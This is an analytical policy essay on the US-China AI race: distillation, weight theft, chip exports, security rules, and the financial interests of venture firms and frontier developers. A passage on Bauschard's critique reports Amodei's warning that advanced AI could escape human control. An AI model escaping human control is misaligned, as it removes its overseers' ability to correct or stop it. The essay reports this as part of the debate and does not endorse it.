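People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on copying. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says that training on a frontier model's answers gives a developer an excellent start in reasoning. But he thinks it is far from the main cause of Chinese progress, and that stopping it would not massively hamper Chinese companies. He also says Western developers do something similar when they pay people to write training data, which he calls distilling from humans.

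If Beren is right, an accelerationist can consistently believe that Chinese developers are good enough to overtake America if it slows down, and that, because they are this good, stopping them from distilling American models wouldn't set them back much. Critics tend to overlook this combination. The two beliefs concern only what Chinese companies have gained from distillation so far, so someone who holds them could still worry about the theft of a much better model.

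Some technologies leak slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody has fully written down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, APIs and researchers who change jobs. No security rule could have stopped DeepSeek from learning from o1 what was possible. For leaks of that kind, s is near zero, as the futility argument requires, but announcing a model does not in itself leak its weights.

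*America First* adds that some regulation could widen the American lead, because a law can delay a model's release without delaying the company's research. Chinese developers would have to keep distilling an older model while the company's own staff used the newer one. But American customers would also wait longer, and the company would hold more unreleased models for a spy to steal.

### If leads last only months

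There are two arguments that a stolen model matters little, and they have different consequences for the race argument. The first is that the theft would gain China only a month or so. This is a claim about g, and a person who makes it can still treat each month of lead as important. The second is that adoption decides the outcome and a few months' lead at the frontier does not. In that case the months lost to a safety law don't decide it either, so a person who takes this view can't consistently dismiss the theft and also oppose the law for shortening America's lead.

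A firm like a16z can avoid this problem by judging both theft and regulation by how much they reduce the adoption of American AI. If a spy steals a model but takes no customers from American companies, while a badly written law keeps American hospitals and startups from using AI, then the law does more damage. This argument is coherent, and it justifies opposing laws like Colorado's. It gives little reason to oppose a law that covers only the developers of the largest models, unless that law also makes AI scarcer or more expensive for everyone else.

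People also disagree about whether a short lead is worth defending. Gwern writes in *Winning Arms Races* that if America won, other countries would know it was possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and they could "borrow/steal/imitate" the first one. Arbel and Tokson think that the contest has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings only small rewards. If so, a country loses little by passing a law that shortens its lead.

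However, Strange Loop Canon argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves and the race is close, every month could matter, and regulation that slowed America meaningfully could be a disaster. It does not put much weight on that scenario. If a decisive moment does come, and America's lead at that moment is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, a one-week delay would erase that lead in about 2% of cases. If the lead could only be between zero and three months, the figure is about 8%.

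If the AI race with China has a decisive moment, even a week's delay from regulation could change who wins. Accelerationists who believe in such a moment can reasonably make this argument, but it applies more strongly to theft. A week's delay changes the winner only if the lead is a week or less, while stealing the newest weights just before the decisive moment erases a lead of any length.

The reactions to DeepSeek's R1 showed this choice. According to Lawfare's account of the mood in early 2025, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and Amodei cited it as a reason to further cut Chinese access to advanced chips. Both took a rival's rapid catching up as a reason to try harder, but it is also a reason to expect that rivals will soon catch up with the next American lead.

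### The reply that computing power decides the race

An accelerationist can answer the copying objection by saying that leaks give China ideas but not chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. With more capacity, American companies can try more approaches, support many different developers and sell AI services abroad. China could have models nearly as good as America's and still be unable to run them for enough people.

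The best way to reconcile fear of China with indifference to theft is probably to argue that America's advantage lies in its chips. If so, America could lose all its AI secrets and keep its advantage, because the thief would lack the chips to run many copies of a stolen model. The argument is less reassuring about the use of stolen models for hacking and espionage, which takes only a few copies.

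The reply also weakens the race argument. If computing power decides the race, laws like SB 53 hardly affect it, as Alexander calculated, while selling chips to China affects it a great deal. Someone who dismisses theft because of an advantage in computing power, but supports the chip sales, supports giving up the advantage that was supposed to make theft harmless.

Supporters of the sales sometimes say that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he asks such people whether America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter than those under discussion, since the expense would presumably make American engineers more efficient too. He says they then go back to thinking that obstacles are bad. His account is one-sided, but the question is a fair test of their argument.

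Another argument for the sales is that chip controls won't hold China back forever. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, says the restrictions give American companies "a handful of years of lead time" and that China will eventually make advanced chips itself. That may well be right, but someone who thinks a lead of a handful of years is too short to be worth protecting can hardly object to a safety law because it delays companies by a few days.

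### Which defenses fit together

Accelerationists can argue, without contradicting themselves, that China can't be kept from stealing models and that stolen models would be worth little anyway. A lawyer does the same when arguing that a client was not at the scene and that, even if he was, he acted in self-defense. The combination is slightly odd, since it implies that Beijing will spend almost any amount to steal something of little value, but governments do sometimes waste money on spying.

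Other pairs of claims conflict. Strange Loop Canon says that companies already protect their weights according to their value, which is in the billions of dollars, and that espionage does not appear to drive Chinese innovation. That is a sensible reason to think a new rule would add little, but it is incompatible with Andreessen's view that American developers are fully penetrated, so an opponent of the rule has to choose between the two. Likewise, the more credit an accelerationist gives Chinese engineers for their own progress, the less of that progress nightly downloads can explain.

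The claim that distillation isn't theft conflicts with none of the others, because it concerns only law and fairness.

The most coherent accelerationist position is roughly that Chinese developers are talented and would keep going if America slowed, that computing power and adoption matter more than having the best model for a few months, and that startups do much to spread AI. On this view, the government should avoid burdening startups and need not worry much about stolen weights. Most of what a16z published in 2026 fits this position, so critics are wrong to treat the firm's views as plainly contradictory.

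But the position is more modest than the campaign a16z helped pay for. It gives no China-related reason to oppose a security rule that covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also doesn't support Leading the Future's warning that bills like the RAISE Act would open the door for China, at least once lawmakers had exempted startups. Andreessen's own remarks about total penetration fit the position least well.

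### Aschenbrenner and Khosla

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the race as seriously as any accelerationist but reached the opposite conclusion about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that everything America invests in AI is wasted if China can steal the result. He quoted Andreessen's lines about Swiss cheese and nightly downloads as a description of the problem, but left out the follow-up in which Andreessen called the whole argument absurd.

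Aschenbrenner answers the objection that security would slow American developers by comparing the slowdown with theft. If security slows research by 10%, America keeps an edge that grows at 90% of full speed, whereas it keeps no edge if China steals everything at once. He adds that a single company may reasonably refuse to accept the slowdown if its competitors won't, even though the country would be better off if they all accepted it. This is an argument for a binding rule, although he doesn't present it as one.

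His comparison assumes that everything leaks without the security and nothing leaks with it. The model above is less favorable to his case. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months a year, so with g at five months, the security must cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 24 percentage points. If that chance is 30% without the security, it must stop four thefts out of five. If theft is almost certain, as Aschenbrenner believed, stopping one in four is enough. His position is consistent too, and whether he or the accelerationists are right depends mostly on p and s.

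He pointed out that some trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy the company's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He thought only dozens of people at each AI developer needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them. This is the best reply to the futility argument as it applies to ideas, although a trading firm does not have to withstand a foreign intelligence service that has made it a top priority.

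Aschenbrenner thought only the government could protect the weights well enough. A security expert had told him that China could probably still steal them even after a crash security program by private companies, and that reducing the odds to single digits would more or less require a government project. He wanted data centers as secure as military bases, cleared staff, constant monitoring and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. Andreessen had listed much the same measures to argue that comparing AI to the atomic bomb was absurd, but Aschenbrenner accepted the comparison and most of what followed from it.

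Others have since worked on making such protection practical. In a talk titled *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about forty people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of RAND's highest security level within three years. If they succeed, s will rise, but researchers will still have to put up with the restrictions.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Those two years have passed, and Chinese models trail by months. He could attribute the small gap to leaks, but distillation, published research and good Chinese engineering could explain it equally well. Nobody outside the intelligence services can tell how much espionage contributed.

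Some critics reject Aschenbrenner's approach altogether. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is a serious objection to racing, but accelerationists can't easily use it against Aschenbrenner because they also talk about beating China.

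Khosla's case shows that the claims can be combined without Aschenbrenner's dramatic assumptions. In March 2026 he told Fortune that America was in a "techno-economic war with China" and had to win, because the winner in AI would gain economic power and influence everywhere from Southeast Asia to Europe (Gordon (2026), *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). Two years earlier he had said that the government should provide and require protection for the most advanced AI, so he treats theft as part of the danger from China. Khosla also said he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI, which by then included relaxing some of the limits on technology sales to China. It is unclear whether he agrees with that part, but if he does, he faces the same question as the other supporters of chip sales.

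### Palihapitiya's "China boogeyman"

Palihapitiya at first seems the clearest case of an investor who dismisses the Chinese threat when it is inconvenient. He complained of a "China boogeyman" in a post on X in July 2026, when officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. WIRED quotes his argument that a ban would protect the equity of 5,000 investors in OpenAI and Anthropic at everyone else's expense.

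Earlier he had sounded very different. Rude Vulture, a minor website whose quotations deserve some caution, quotes him as saying that "the war with China is existential". The contrast is less sharp in context, because he went on to say that America has a very good chance of winning if the conflict stays on the battlefield of AI and economic prowess, and he worried about what would happen if it turned into something else. Someone who expects to win an economic contest can consistently oppose protection from foreign products.

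The July post is about who would gain from a ban, and it also does not deny that Chinese companies copied American models. It can be correct about who would gain even if every accusation against Moonshot AI is true. Its weakness is that the danger from China may be real even if investors in closed developers exaggerate it.

The post raises a difficulty for the accelerationists as a group. Palihapitiya accuses the frontier developers of using fear of China to get the policy they want, and Hyams accuses the people behind Leading the Future of the same thing. Anyone who finds the accusation convincing against Anthropic should at least consider it when a super PAC tells voters that a state safety bill would help China.

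### The same test for safety advocates and Anthropic

Accelerationists can accuse Anthropic of inconsistency in return. Anthropic says that a Chinese lead would be terrible and that the government should therefore restrict chip exports and distillation, but it does not conclude that the government should avoid safety laws. Accelerationists can ask why China is dangerous enough to justify export controls that cost American companies billions in sales, but not dangerous enough to rule out regulation that might slow those companies down.

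Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, estimates that America was at least several months ahead of China and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A safety law that delayed American developers by a few days would have a trivial effect by comparison. Someone can therefore judge the controls and the law by their effect on the lead and support both.

The estimate is open to doubt, though. America has limited chip exports to China since 2022 and has far more computing power, but its lead in AI has averaged seven months. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of data centers abroad and distillation. It also cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If Chinese developers stay close despite that gap, computing power may contribute less to a lead than Anthropic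 thinks.

Anthropic accepts more of the race argument than its opponents usually notice. Its paper warns that governments in a neck-and-neck race may become reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind, and gives this as one reason to build a large lead. Amodei later went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, as Bauschard reports, says that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. So he and the accelerationists agree that China limits how far America can slow down, but disagree about what that limit is. He also doesn't want officials to wait for the larger lead, and wrote in June 2026 that governments' early steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

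Bauschard objects that nobody has said what America is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better drones or AI in more of its factories. This makes Amodei's rule hard to apply, because a government that meant to use up exactly its lead would not know when to stop. Even for models alone, estimates of the gap in 2026 have ranged from about three to about eight months.

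Anthropic also has its own version of the copying problem, because it says Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models. If that is right, they would slow somewhat whenever the Americans did, and America could slow by somewhat more than its lead without falling behind. But Amodei's limit makes the most sense if China advances independently. The two views are consistent only if the government first stops the copying and then uses the resulting lead to slow down. A successful crackdown on distillation would also weaken the argument of safety advocates who, like Hyams, count on copying to make an American slowdown safe.

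Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei's warning that advanced AI might escape human control, because Amodei treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and, if they avoided that, could dominate democracies militarily. But he also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" that risk, and he needs more evidence for this than his own company's good intentions.

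This side is also selective in what it emphasizes. Anthropic's paper makes recommendations on chips, distillation and exports of American AI. None would require developers to guard their weights, although weight theft could shrink America's lead more than distillation. Anthropic did support SB 53, whose security clause is weak. The paper calls distillation attacks "systematic industrial espionage" but asks for a law to clarify that they are illegal, which tends to confirm the accelerationists' point that current law doesn't clearly treat them as theft.

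The safety side can be careless about evidence too. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford describes distillation as essentially stealing American technology and says it lets China build better AI than it otherwise could. The second claim is very likely true, but without an estimate of how much better, a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on stopping distillation. Similarly, a16z claims that state laws slow developers down but doesn't estimate by how much. David Sacks, a critic of safety regulation, told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so people on both sides believe that China copies.

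Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while trying to ban everything that makes them good. Amodei's proposals would affect the strongest open models most, because their makers can't withdraw the weights if a danger appears later. A strict safety test could amount to a ban on those models. Weaker open models would presumably pass, so Amodei's position is consistent, but he could be franker about what it would mean for the strongest ones.

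In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is more candid about motives. He says that people in the safety movement may have "other priorities layered on top" of winning the race, but do want to win it. California's legislators wrote SB 53 mainly to prevent catastrophes, and its protection of model weights against Chinese spies is more of a useful side effect. A bill that required only security would test both camps better. Safety advocates would have to support it without getting their other demands, and accelerationists couldn't oppose it with the objections they raised against SB 1047's audits, liability and kill switch.

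## What the advocates and their opponents stand to gain

Nearly everyone prominent in this dispute would gain or lose money from the policies at issue. a16z and Y Combinator own stakes in many startups that need AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell those models. Each side treats the other's financial interests as evidence of bad faith. But the holdings are more mixed than that, partly because the best-known accelerationist investors also own shares in OpenAI.

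### How a venture fund earns money

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. Its backers, called limited partners, are often pension funds, universities and rich families. According to StrictlyVC's *X tries to tamp down controversy over Grok’s sexual images*, a16z's limited partners include CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, which put in $400 million in 2023, and Sanabil, an arm of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The firm buys shares in young companies and profits if someone later buys the company or its shares start trading on a stock exchange.

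FINTRX's *Andreessen Horowitz* reports that a16z manages $106 billion and charges a percentage of those assets and a fee based on performance. Firms in the industry commonly charge 2% of assets a year and 20% of the profits. On those terms, a $1 billion fund that tripled its money would pay the firm $400 million from the profits alone.

Most startups return little, so a few huge successes have to pay for the rest. Databricks, which sells data and AI tools to businesses, is a16z's biggest. In *The Power Brokers*, an essay published in a16z's newsletter, McCormick says that the firm led an early funding round that valued Databricks at $44 million and got 24.9% of the company. Investors now value it at $134 billion, about 3,000 times as much, though later share sales will have diluted a16z's stake. Databricks makes up 23% of the net value of everything a16z's funds hold.

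A venture firm has a reason to dislike rules that burden small companies, even if the average burden is light, because such rules may stop the one startup whose returns would have paid for all the firm's other investments.

The race with China also helps a16z raise money. Coverager's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion* reports that Horowitz presented the firm's new funds in January 2026 as part of a technological competition with China. He also connected the funds to politics, warning that America would probably lose its lead in technology "if we fail to push the policies of the country in the right direction", according to Pulse 2.0's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises Over $15 Billion Across New Funds*.

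### Why cheap models help most startups

Most AI startups don't train a large model from scratch. They pay a developer like OpenAI for answers, or run an open model on rented computers, and build a product around it. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from Foundation Capital, another venture firm, says the cost of running models has pushed many AI startups' margins down to 45%, which means they keep 45 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs. On sales of $10 million, that leaves $4.5 million for engineers and salespeople, compared with $8 million at an 80% margin. Cheaper models also make it worthwhile to build products for markets that would otherwise be too small.

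Y Combinator has an especially large stake in the price of AI models. Of the 196 startups that presented at its September 2026 Demo Day, where each new class pitches to investors, 149 (76%) work on AI or machine learning, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026). The firm's older companies depend less on AI. In May, Y Combinator's directory (2026) listed 1,441 AI startups among more than 5,000 companies. At the same Demo Day, Garry Tan advised doing nothing about distillation. That would suit most of the new class, since Chinese models are among the cheapest good ones they can use.

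a16z has already made a great deal of money from companies that benefit from a wide choice of models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, began with other companies' models and then built its own on top of open ones, as Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), in *Investing in Mirendil*, recount on a16z's website. SpaceX bought Cursor in August for $60 billion in stock. The same week, Stripe agreed to pay around $8 billion for OpenRouter. Newcomer's *The Week In Short* put a16z's share of the two deals at more than $8 billion, on investments of about $320 million.

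### Holdings on both sides

a16z also owns part of OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a16z had co-led a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. Sequoia took part as well. McCormick lists ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies as a16z investments, using valuations from September 2025, and they include OpenAI, SpaceX, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer. Anthropic was worth $183 billion that month, enough for the top fifteen, so its absence from the list suggests that a16z owned none of it.

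The firm has backed open models for almost as long. a16z's *Investing in Mistral* begins "AI should be open". Sifted reports that the firm invested in Mistral in 2023 and 2024 and led the first round for Black Forest Labs, which makes open image models. In 2025 a16z led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines, according to NeuronFeed's *Thinking Machines Lab · Seed*. The startup released its first model, with open weights, in July 2026.

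| a16z investment | What it makes | a16z's part | What cheap Chinese open models do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Co-led the March 2026 round | Compete with its product |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Rockets, and mostly closed models | Investor, and received shares for Cursor | Compete with its AI business |
| Mistral | Open models | Invested in two rounds | Compete with its product |
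| Thinking Machines | An open model | Led the $2 billion round | Compete, but also supplied training data |
| Databricks | Data and AI tools for businesses | Invested in all twelve rounds | Lower its costs |
| Inferact | Software for running open models | Investor | Bring it more users |

A ban on Chinese models would have removed competitors of several a16z companies but raised costs for Databricks and many smaller startups. a16z owns a stake in OpenAI, which puts it among the investors Palihapitiya said such a ban would protect, but it signed the July letter against restricting open models.

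Y Combinator may be in a similar position. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, heard from an unnamed source that it owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion. Y Combinator's standard terms give it 7% of each startup. If OpenAI had to cut its prices, Y Combinator would lose 0.6% of whatever OpenAI's customers saved, and gain 7% of whatever its own startups saved. It would come out ahead if its startups accounted for more than

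0.6 / 7 ≈ 9%

of the savings. This treats a dollar of lost sales at OpenAI as equal in value to a dollar saved at a startup, which is only roughly right, and later investors will have diluted many of the 7% stakes. The calculation can't be repeated for a16z, because OpenAI didn't say how much of the company a16z owns.

OpenAI has been acquiring stakes in Y Combinator's startups too. In May 2026 it offered every company in the current class $2 million in credits for its models in exchange for shares, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Offers YC Startups $2M in Tokens for Equity* (2026). A startup that accepts has less reason to look for a cheaper model until the credits run out.

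Cheap models help most of the companies that venture firms back, but they threaten the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Those two received over 60% of all the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The 60% overstates how much venture firms themselves have at risk, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were the main investors in OpenAI's round. The threat may also be smaller than it looks. The Axios article acknowledges that its writer suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek might be an "extinction-level event" for firms that had bet everything on frontier developers, and that those developers' revenues then grew enormously.

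These holdings give a16z a different interest in each kind of theft. If a spy stole OpenAI's weights, OpenAI's shareholders could lose money, and a16z's other startups would gain nothing unless the thief published the model. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain playing down weight theft well. It better explains opposing a security rule, because OpenAI's owners would pay for the protection while much of the benefit went to the rest of the country. Distillation reduces OpenAI's sales but gives other companies in a16z's portfolio cheaper models.

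Leading the Future's campaign also makes more sense given OpenAI's interests. The safety laws it fought hardest mainly affect the largest developers, including OpenAI, and do little to the startups a16z says it is defending. A16z owns part of OpenAI, whose president helped fund the campaign. This is an inference about motive, and the amount spent doesn't fit it perfectly. If Alexander is right that these laws add a percent or two to training costs, protecting OpenAI from them was hardly worth such a large campaign. Fear of heavier laws later would explain the spending better.

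### What OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain

A closed developer earns money each time a customer uses its model. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) explains that open developers have a harder time making money because anyone can run their models without paying. Newcomer reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI, as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Those shares are worth more if buyers expect the companies to keep their customers.

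Foundation Capital says that Chinese open-weight models received over 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in July 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. OpenRouter's customers change models more readily than most, but the shift is large enough to give companies that sell closed models reason to worry.

Stopping distillation would make it slower and more expensive for Chinese competitors to keep up. Calling it theft also has a commercial advantage, because a developer whose customer breaks a contract has to find and sue the customer itself, while a victim of theft can ask the government for help. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, already says his agency regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. In the same article, advocates of open models warn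 that this could amount to a restriction on all such models, including those whose developers distilled nothing. A cautious company might avoid every Chinese model if its lawyers couldn't tell which ones were legal.

OpenAI supports open models more in public than it seems to in its lobbying. It signed the July letter, but Foundation Capital says OpenAI has reportedly lobbied alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models, so it gave up very little by signing. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese models is "not an argument against openness" and shows the need for a national framework, but didn't explain how that framework would treat those models. Foundation Capital and Masnick both think Anthropic's proposals would come close to a ban.

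A safety measure can also protect a business from competition. Bornstein and Aubakirova point out that Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research as well as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. An AI that speeds up AI research could be dangerous if misused, but it would also be very useful to a startup competing with Anthropic, and a16z has just invested in Mirendil, which hopes to sell such a tool.

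Anthropic and OpenAI don't always want the same rules, which counts against the simplest charge of regulatory capture, that AI developers support strict safety laws mainly to keep out competitors. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue developers that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions. If the charge were right, OpenAI should have wanted the strict version too, since it faces nearly all the same competitors. Such laws may cost Anthropic less, because it already does much of the testing and sells itself as the careful company.

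### How much weight to give a financial interest

Foundation Capital writes that "everyone in this fight is self-interested", including itself. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, almost every argument in the dispute would fail. When Paul Graham, a Y Combinator founder, commented publicly on OpenAI's chief executive, Gruber took the sensible view that a stake in OpenAI didn't invalidate Graham's opinion but that journalists should have disclosed it.

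A person's word is weaker evidence when they have an interest in the matter, because interested people tend to say the same thing whether or not it is true. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that an investor would say regulation helps China if that were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. A listener who started with even odds should move only to about 53% after hearing the investor say it. If the chances for someone with nothing to gain were 90% and 30%, hearing it from that person should move the listener to 75%. The speaker's interest doesn't matter for an argument whose premises the listener can check, because the argument is equally good whoever makes it.

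When people stand to gain from an argument, readers also have reason to look for evidence those people left out. Ramaswamy and Perault cited Chinese models' peak share of usage on OpenRouter, which a16z partly owned, but left out the much lower average. Anthropic published exact counts of Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude, but no estimate of how much those exchanges improved Chinese models. Both companies gave true figures that made their case look stronger than the fuller evidence does.

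It can be hard to tell whether an advocate's financial interest or belief came first. Andreessen argued for open-source AI in June 2023, about six months before a16z announced its investment in Mistral. He may have believed in open models and then invested in one, which would be normal for an investor. McCormick says that a16z tells the public the same things it tells its own staff. This would be good evidence of sincerity if he were neutral, but he readily admits that he isn't, because Andreessen has money in his fund and he used to advise a16z's cryptocurrency business.

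### Actions that would show conviction

Better evidence would come from cases where conviction and self-interest favor different actions. A firm that sincerely feared China should support anti-theft measures that cost its startups nothing, such as the House bill for a voluntary security playbook. Neither a16z nor Y Combinator appears to have endorsed the bill. This suggests that theft is a low priority for them, but it is weak evidence about whether they act from greed, because a firm that owns part of OpenAI would gain if the government helped OpenAI protect itself for free.

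A position that hurt one of an advocate's own investments would also be telling, but in nearly every example from a large venture firm, the position also helps another of its investments, because the firm owns companies on both sides of the issue. Andreessen took a position against an investment in a small way when he compared OpenAI's security to Swiss cheese in March 2024, since a16z had reportedly bought OpenAI shares the year before. Sequoia, which has also invested in OpenAI, went further by proposing that frontier developers sell training rights. That could take a good deal of business from OpenAI, but it would help many of Sequoia's startups.

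Sincerity is easier to judge by whether people change their minds when the evidence goes against them. California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, so anyone who sincerely believed that such laws would slow American developers could now check whether the companies it covers have slowed down, and report the result even if they have not. a16z does not appear to have done this.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic acts out of conviction. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this also made it harder for those companies to distill Claude. Anthropic's support for the stricter Massachusetts bill is better evidence, because the bill would have imposed costs on the company without obviously protecting it from competitors.

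Anthropic would reveal the most about itself by accepting or rejecting a binding duty to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services. Such a duty would be expensive, and much of the benefit would go to the public. Anthropic says a Chinese lead would be a disaster, so it should want this rule more than almost any other. Beyond supporting SB 53, it does not appear to have asked for such a rule.
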